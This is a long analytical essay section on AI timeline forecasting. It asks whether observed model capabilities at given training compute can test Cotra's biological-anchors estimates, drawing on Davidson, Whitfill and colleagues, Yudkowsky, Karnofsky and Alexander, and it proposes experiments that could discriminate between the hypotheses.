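One reader objected that computing power, rather than human labor, often limits AI research, so automating the researchers might not speed it up much. The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that the company's capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3x to 3x, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the speed-up. It found no bottleneck that would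 stop further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra now works at METR, though she describes the investigation as her colleagues' work. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes her reaction that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's safety policy appears to have been crossed already. Her remark doesn't include a new date for transformative AI, and a doubling is still well short of the manyfold acceleration she had in mind in 2022.

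## Can capability at a given compute test a claim about required compute?

A model's capability at a given compute can't test a claim about required compute without an extra assumption about how ability grows as training compute nears the requirement. Cotra's hypotheses don't include one. The proposed assumptions differ so much that GPT-5's abilities can imply a requirement anywhere from about 3e30 to 6e35 FLOP.

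### What a threshold leaves open

Each hypothesis about the compute required for TAI implies only that TAI can't be trained with less. Suppose a hypothesis puts the requirement at 1e34 FLOP. A model trained with 1e30 FLOP of 2020-equivalent compute might be good only at board games, or it might write most of the world's software, and either would fit the hypothesis. An impressive model is therefore evidence for a low requirement over a high one only if models just below the threshold should look different from models far below it.

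People often guess how capability will rise with compute between current models and TAI without saying that they are guessing. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander writes that Cotra's anchors fit both the progress made since 2020 and his own sense of the distance left, which is such a guess. Crox made a similar guess when he cut the compute requirement in Davidson's model by nearly four orders of magnitude because of what the systems of late 2024 could do.

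Success is also stronger evidence than failure, because the hypotheses concern the minimum compute needed. If a model learns a task with a given amount of compute, that amount is enough for the task. If it fails, another developer might have succeeded with the same amount and better methods.

### Davidson's link between partial and full automation

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy explicitly links capability at a given compute to required compute. He estimates how much more 2020-equivalent compute it takes to train AI that can perform all cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them, weighted by their economic value in 2020. The AI must be able to do the tasks "readily", meaning that organisations would profit from adapting their work to it and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. His best guess is 4 OOM, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible.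 In his central scenario, AI can perform 20% of cognitive tasks at 1e32 FLOP and all of them at 1e36.

Davidson describes his evidence as weak, and the pieces disagree:

| Evidence | Reasoning | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ability against training compute | GPT-3 used about 300 times GPT-2's compute, and crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size | About 5 OOM |
| Brain size | A brain 10% bigger adds perhaps 5 IQ points, so one ten times bigger would add about 120, and a model ten times bigger might need 100 times the training compute | About 2 OOM |
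| Limits of existing models | A 300-fold scale-up, to 1e27 FLOP, would probably not reach 20% | Under 9 OOM |
| Trouble with automating part of a job | Firms must reorganise work around a partial tool, so reaching 20% may take nearly as much ability as reaching 100% | Shorter |
| Horizon length | Short-horizon training might be enough for 20% of tasks while the rest need long horizons | Over 5 OOM |

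Subtracting a gap from one of Cotra's medians gives the compute at which AI should reach the 20% mark. The table does this for three gaps. "Passed" means that the result is below 1.2e29 FLOP, Grok 4's adjusted total if algorithms improved 3x a year.

| Hypothesis | Median for TAI | 20% mark, 1 OOM gap | 20% mark, 4 OOM gap | 20% mark, 8 OOM gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1e31 | 1e30 | 1e27 (passed) | 1e23 (passed) |
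| Medium horizon | 3e34 | 3e33 | 3e30 | 3e26 (passed) |
| Long horizon | 1e38 | 1e37 | 1e34 | 1e30 |

With a gap of 4 OOM, the short-horizon and medium-horizon hypotheses disagree about the models of 2025. Grok 4 should be well past the 20% mark under the short-horizon hypothesis and more than an OOM short of it under the medium-horizon one. Anyone who accepts that gap and thinks the models of 2025 fell far short of 20% should lower the weight on short horizons. With a gap of 1 OOM, neither hypothesis puts Grok 4 past the mark, and with a gap of 8 both do. (An 8 OOM gap would also put GPT-3 past the mark under the short-horizon hypothesis, which nobody believes, so that pairing is out.)

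It is also hard to tell whether AI has reached the 20% mark. Davidson estimates that AI at that level could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable. Output has not risen by nearly that much, but "readily" refers to what firms could do, even if they haven't done it yet, and Davidson acknowledges that the share of tasks will be hard to measure. His endpoint is also stricter than Cotra's. In his model, automating half of all cognitive tasks would multiply output by two to eight, so growth could speed up tenfold before AI can do everything.

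The last row of the evidence table raises a more serious problem, because it makes the size of the gap depend on the hypothesis being tested. If a fifth of cognitive work needs only short feedback and the rest needs months of it, the gap is widest when the requirement is highest. A long-horizon requirement of 1e38 FLOP with an 8 OOM gap puts the 20% mark at 1e30, within an OOM of Grok 4. Someone who holds that view should expect AI to become very useful soon and then stay well short of TAI for many years, so useful models are weak evidence against it.

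### The circle in 2020-equivalent compute

Researchers calculate 2020-equivalent compute from performance, so a claim that models with more of it perform better is partly true by construction.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a formula that makes the circle easy to see:

log Y = α + γ × (log A + log C)

Y is a model's time horizon on METR's tasks, C is its training compute, and A is the quality of its algorithms. γ is how strongly the horizon responds to compute, and α is a constant. Nobody can observe A, so the researchers solve for its growth:

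growth of A = (growth of Y) / γ − growth of C

The estimated value of γ is 0.454. If horizons double every seven months and training compute grows 3.9x a year, the formula gives algorithmic progress of 3.5x a year, which is the published estimate (95% interval about 2x to 37x). If horizons doubled every four months, it would give about 25x. Faster growth in horizons can't contradict the formula, because the extra growth counts as better algorithms. Only a severe slowdown would look odd, since the formula would imply that algorithms were getting worse if horizons took longer than about 13.5 months to double.

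The 3.5x figure is close to the 3x that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found for text prediction, which suggests that savings measured on one kind of task carry over to another. But developers can optimize for both kinds of task, and nobody can make the same comparison for TAI.

In some fields, the compute saved by better algorithms depends heavily on the level of performance. Alexander's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*, reports Paul Christiano's comparison of a modern chess program with Fritz, which won the 1995 computer chess world championship. Modern algorithms could have won that title with about 50 times less compute. Software matters far more for reaching the 2015 standard, because the old algorithms basically cannot scale up to it. If TAI is as far beyond 2020 methods as modern chess is beyond Fritz, no amount of compute would have been enough in 2020, and any savings multiplier measured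 on easier tasks is too low.

### The same compute, different ability

Training compute doesn't fix what a model can do even within one company. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 benchmarks makes it possible to split OpenAI's recent gains into two parts. The middle column below multiplies the change in the logarithm of training compute by 0.168, their estimate of what extra compute is worth, and the last column is what remains:

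| Step | Gain in capability | Explained by training compute | Left for better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, 23 months | +0.49 | +0.50 | About 0 |
| GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, 6 months | +0.56 | −0.32 | +0.88 |

At the average rate for leading models, better methods should have added about 0.57 in the first step and 0.15 in the second. The calculation instead shows no progress in OpenAI's methods for two years, then three years' worth in six months, probably because OpenAI gave GPT-5 the new reasoning post-training, which GPT-4.5 mostly lacked. Errors in the compute estimates probably contribute too.

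Capability also changes after training ends. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing the harness, without further training. A reasoning model can also work on a problem for longer, which uses more inference compute but no more training compute.

Cotra's bands count only training compute. Davidson's model lets developers reach full automation sooner by using enormous amounts of compute to run AI. If running compute can substitute for training compute, the training compute required for TAI depends on how much compute is used to run it. A model that falls short with one amount of running compute might not fall short with more.

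### How closely compute and time horizons track each other

Whitfill and colleagues ran the cleanest available comparison of time horizons with training compute. They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with models that differ in size but share nearly the same recipe. They inferred the Qwen horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

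One slope, shared by all combinations of model family and benchmark, was fitted to 30 points spanning about four orders of magnitude of training compute. After each combination was given its own starting level, the slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation in time horizon (on logarithmic scales). At that slope, ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the compute.

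The line flattens at the top, where extra compute adds less capability. The researchers suspect this is because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the largest model the least data per parameter. After they corrected for this, the fit rose to 94.9%. A curve that can bend fits slightly better, at 97.2%, so the flattening may be partly real. The researchers call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two model families.

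This close fit holds only within a recipe, because each recipe has its own starting level, which accounts for all the differences between recipes. The scatter across recipes is much larger, and Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute from its benchmark scores was only about a sixth of Epoch AI's later estimate.

OpenAI's total research compute and its models' time horizons also rose along nearly parallel lines from 2018 to 2025, on logarithmic scales. This is weaker evidence, because any two quantities that grow steadily will track each other. Whitfill and colleagues suggest a causal link, because algorithmic progress depends on experiments and experiments take compute. If so, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Using OpenAI's spending projections, they estimate that models will reach a one-month horizon in 2033 rather than 2029. They assume that research labor,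 human or automated, does not limit algorithmic progress, so the projection would fail if AI systems began to speed up research on their own.

The slope can serve as a link between ability and requirement, like Davidson's gap. GPT-5's horizon was about 214 minutes, and its 2020-equivalent compute is 1.6e28 FLOP if algorithms improved 3x a year, or about 6e29 at 6x. The next table extends the line to three horizons that might count as transformative:

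| Horizon taken as the threshold | 2020-equivalent compute, relative to GPT-5 | Requirement at 3x a year | Requirement at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working week (40 hours) | 200 times | 3e30 FLOP | 1e32 FLOP |
| One working month (167 hours) | 5,000 times | 8e31 FLOP | 3e33 FLOP |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 1 million times | 2e34 FLOP | 6e35 FLOP |

The results range from just below the short-horizon median to more than an OOM above the medium-horizon one. The choice of threshold changes the result by almost 4 OOM, and nobody knows the right threshold. METR has suggested one month. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model also extends a trend of time horizon against effective compute until it reaches an automated coder. Its modellers have defended 130 years as a possibly reasonable threshold.

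The line may not describe the leading models. Claude Opus 4.6 came out six months after GPT-5 with a horizon of about 12 hours. At this slope, reaching that horizon would take about 14 times GPT-5's effective compute, but physical compute growing 5x a year would increase only 2.2 times in six months. Either methods improved very quickly or the slope is steeper for agents trained on long tasks, and the horizons alone are not enough to tell which.

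Task length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get harder as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Fitting a slope to models in that range would therefore overstate how much compute helps on longer tasks and make the requirements in the table too low.

### Yudkowsky's case against anchoring on biology

The arguments so far assume that some compute requirement exists and are about how to find it. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argues that biology gives almost no information about that requirement. The essay is a series of imagined conversations with forecasters, starting with the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs 1e13 operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would reach that speed around 2010, leading to human-level AI. Supercomputers reached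 it in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

Yudkowsky says the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much compute is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much compute AI requires at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate only the first. Cotra tries to estimate the third, but Yudkowsky thinks the brain is no better a guide to it than to an AI's power consumption. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines use energy differently from brains, and he expects them to use computation just as differently.

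Yudkowsky also thinks estimates like Cotra's are predictably too high. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel what a chip can do one step after another. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but the reverse is not generally true. The compute required by the best known method also falls as knowledge accumulates. He predicted that whoever builds human-level AI would not simply train a brain-sized model of 3e14 parameters faster. The models of 2025 fit that prediction so far. DeepSeek-V3 has about 1/450 as many parameters and saves much of its compute through mixture-of-experts training, which Yudkowsky had named as a technique that might reduce compute, though he doubted it would succeed.

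He offered a test of Cotra's treatment of algorithms. If compute requirements halve every two to three years, then methods from before the Transformer should match GPT-2 with only about twice its compute, and the methods of 2006 should play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. The first prediction looks badly wrong. GPT-2 took about 1e21 FLOP, and the trend that Gundlach and colleagues found in small experiments implies that an LSTM would need about 2,000 times as much at that scale. Their largest experiments used three orders of magnitude less compute than GPT-2, but the true figure would have to be far below the trend for a factor of two to be right.

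Cotra has a partial defense, because her halving times cover only steady, incremental progress. She treated breakthroughs that make an infeasible task feasible as a separate category. Mark Xu, whom Alexander quotes in his 2022 review, offers another defense. He argues that more compute helps each algorithm only within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. Within that range, old and new algorithms perform similarly, and a new one helps mainly by extending the range. On this view, compute still drives progress, and better algorithms let researchers keep using more of it.

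Xu's account answers part of the objection but makes partial capability weaker evidence. If each method stops improving at some point, a smooth trend up to 1e29 FLOP does not show that the same methods will keep improving up to 1e34. Alexander illustrates the danger with a Victorian scientist who expects ships to reach space once they are as big as the Moon. Ship length really was doubling about every 18 years, and extrapolating that trend gives a date of 2052. Unlike longer ships, which are no closer to space, bigger models do measurably more of the work that TAI would have to do, but how far that improvement will continue is disputed.

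### Karnofsky's answer that the anchors are bounds

Karnofsky, who was running Open Philanthropy when Cotra wrote the draft, agrees with much of this in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He thinks nobody is likely to build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error in a single giant run, and expects narrow systems to spread through the economy, attract money and data, and gradually become broader. He also agrees that compute is not the only obstacle, since developers need researchers, experiments and some way to give a model huge numbers of tries at the important tasks.

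He values the anchors as an upper bound on how long TAI is likely to take. Cotra projects that by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and they would have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He would be mildly surprised if TAI had not arrived by then, and he puts the chance at about 50%. A cheaper method would bring TAI sooner, which is consistent with the bound.

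Karnofsky's defense treats 1e34 FLOP as only an upper bound, so only a run that reached 1e34 without TAI would contradict it. TAI at 1e29 would not, and neither would anything a weaker model does. The six hypotheses then stop competing and become a series of upper bounds, with more confidence in the higher ones. Cotra used them somewhat differently, giving each a probability of being roughly right about the minimum compute required. She thought some of her assumptions made the estimates too high and others made them too low, so she offered the result as a rough central estimate.

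Yudkowsky had also anticipated the soft upper bound argument, and objected that it assumes the method works at all. He suspected that a GPT-style model scaled up to brain size would level off not far above GPT-3's ability, at about the level he expected of GPT-4. GPT-4.5 is some evidence against an early plateau, since OpenAI used about 19 times GPT-4's compute and got almost exactly the gain that the Llama-based slope predicts. But that model was far below brain size, and most of the gains since then have come from methods that were not part of the original GPT approach.

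Karnofsky also answered the 20-watt comparison, saying he would take a power-based anchor seriously if AI improved systematically as it used more power and had become insect-like at about the power an insect uses. In 2021 he thought compute met similar conditions. Compute now meets the second condition less well, because DeepSeek-V3 writes working code while running on less compute than a mouse's brain.

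### Has the paradigm shifted?

In 2026 Alexander partly defended Cotra's method. He had read Yudkowsky as predicting a paradigm change too large to count as algorithmic progress, and he sees no such change so far. Scaling laws have mostly held. Compute used at run time did change the trend in time horizons around 2024, but he considers this a small change in a quantity Cotra wasn't measuring. He thinks her date was too late mainly because she assumed slow algorithmic progress. He still credits Yudkowsky with getting the dates about right. Yudkowsky had argued that either deep learning would succeed early or somebody would find a better paradigm before 2050, and deep learning does seem to be succeeding early.

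One critic replied that run-time compute is just the sort of change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 had broken the steady growth in training compute between GPT generations, and the critic considered that steady growth the one thing Cotra relied on. The critic also objected to averaging the anchors, because if the process that produced the highest and lowest is unreliable, the middle ones are suspect too. Alexander had argued that the extremes roughly cancel and leave the plausible middle.

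A defender of Cotra answered that running a model for longer soon costs more than hiring a person, so developers can't keep replacing training with run-time compute. Both sides have a point. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning methods saved about a factor of ten in pre-training compute, or 1 OOM. The hypotheses span 13 OOM, so this shift is too small to change which bands are within reach, but it is large enough to distort a comparison between two models with similar training compute, such as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. People use those comparisons to infer required compute from capability.

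### Observations that would discriminate

A developer could remove much of the circularity by training models at 1e24, 1e25 and 1e26 FLOP with the architecture, data preparation and training method used for GPT-3 in 2020. The largest run would cost roughly $100 million at the price per FLOP implied by Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4. Comparing the results with GPT-4 and later models would either measure the multiplier directly near the frontier or show that the 2020 methods had stopped improving with more compute, in which case no multiplier exists.

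A sweep could also vary the length of practice episodes. Developers would hold total compute fixed, train versions of one model on episodes lasting a minute, an hour or a day, and test them all on work that takes people weeks. If the versions did equally well, that would support the short-horizon hypothesis. If only those trained on long episodes could do the work, that would support the medium-horizon and long-horizon hypotheses. Hilton and colleagues varied the horizon for a model that recognised handwritten digits, but the results for real jobs could be very different.

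A plateau could favor the hypotheses with high requirements, or the 10% probability Cotra gives to none of the hypotheses being right. It would have to appear on hard, open-ended tasks and persist through perhaps a hundredfold increase in compute, with several companies trying different methods, because plateaus can have other causes. The flattening in Llama 3.1 may reflect a shortage of training text, and scores on an easy benchmark flatten when models already answer nearly every question correctly. According to Xu, one recipe can also stop improving while the next one continues to improve.

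Even after TAI arrived, people could still disagree about which of Cotra's hypotheses was right unless someone had measured how much algorithmic progress had reduced the compute required. If a company trained a transformative model in mid-2028 with 1e27 FLOP, its 2020-equivalent compute would depend on the rate of progress over the previous eight years. It would be about 7e30 FLOP at 3x a year, which is close to the short-horizon median, 2e33 at 6x, which is close to the genome median, and 1e35 at 10x, which is above the medium-horizon median. The model would also show only that this much compute was enough, since another developer might have succeeded with less.
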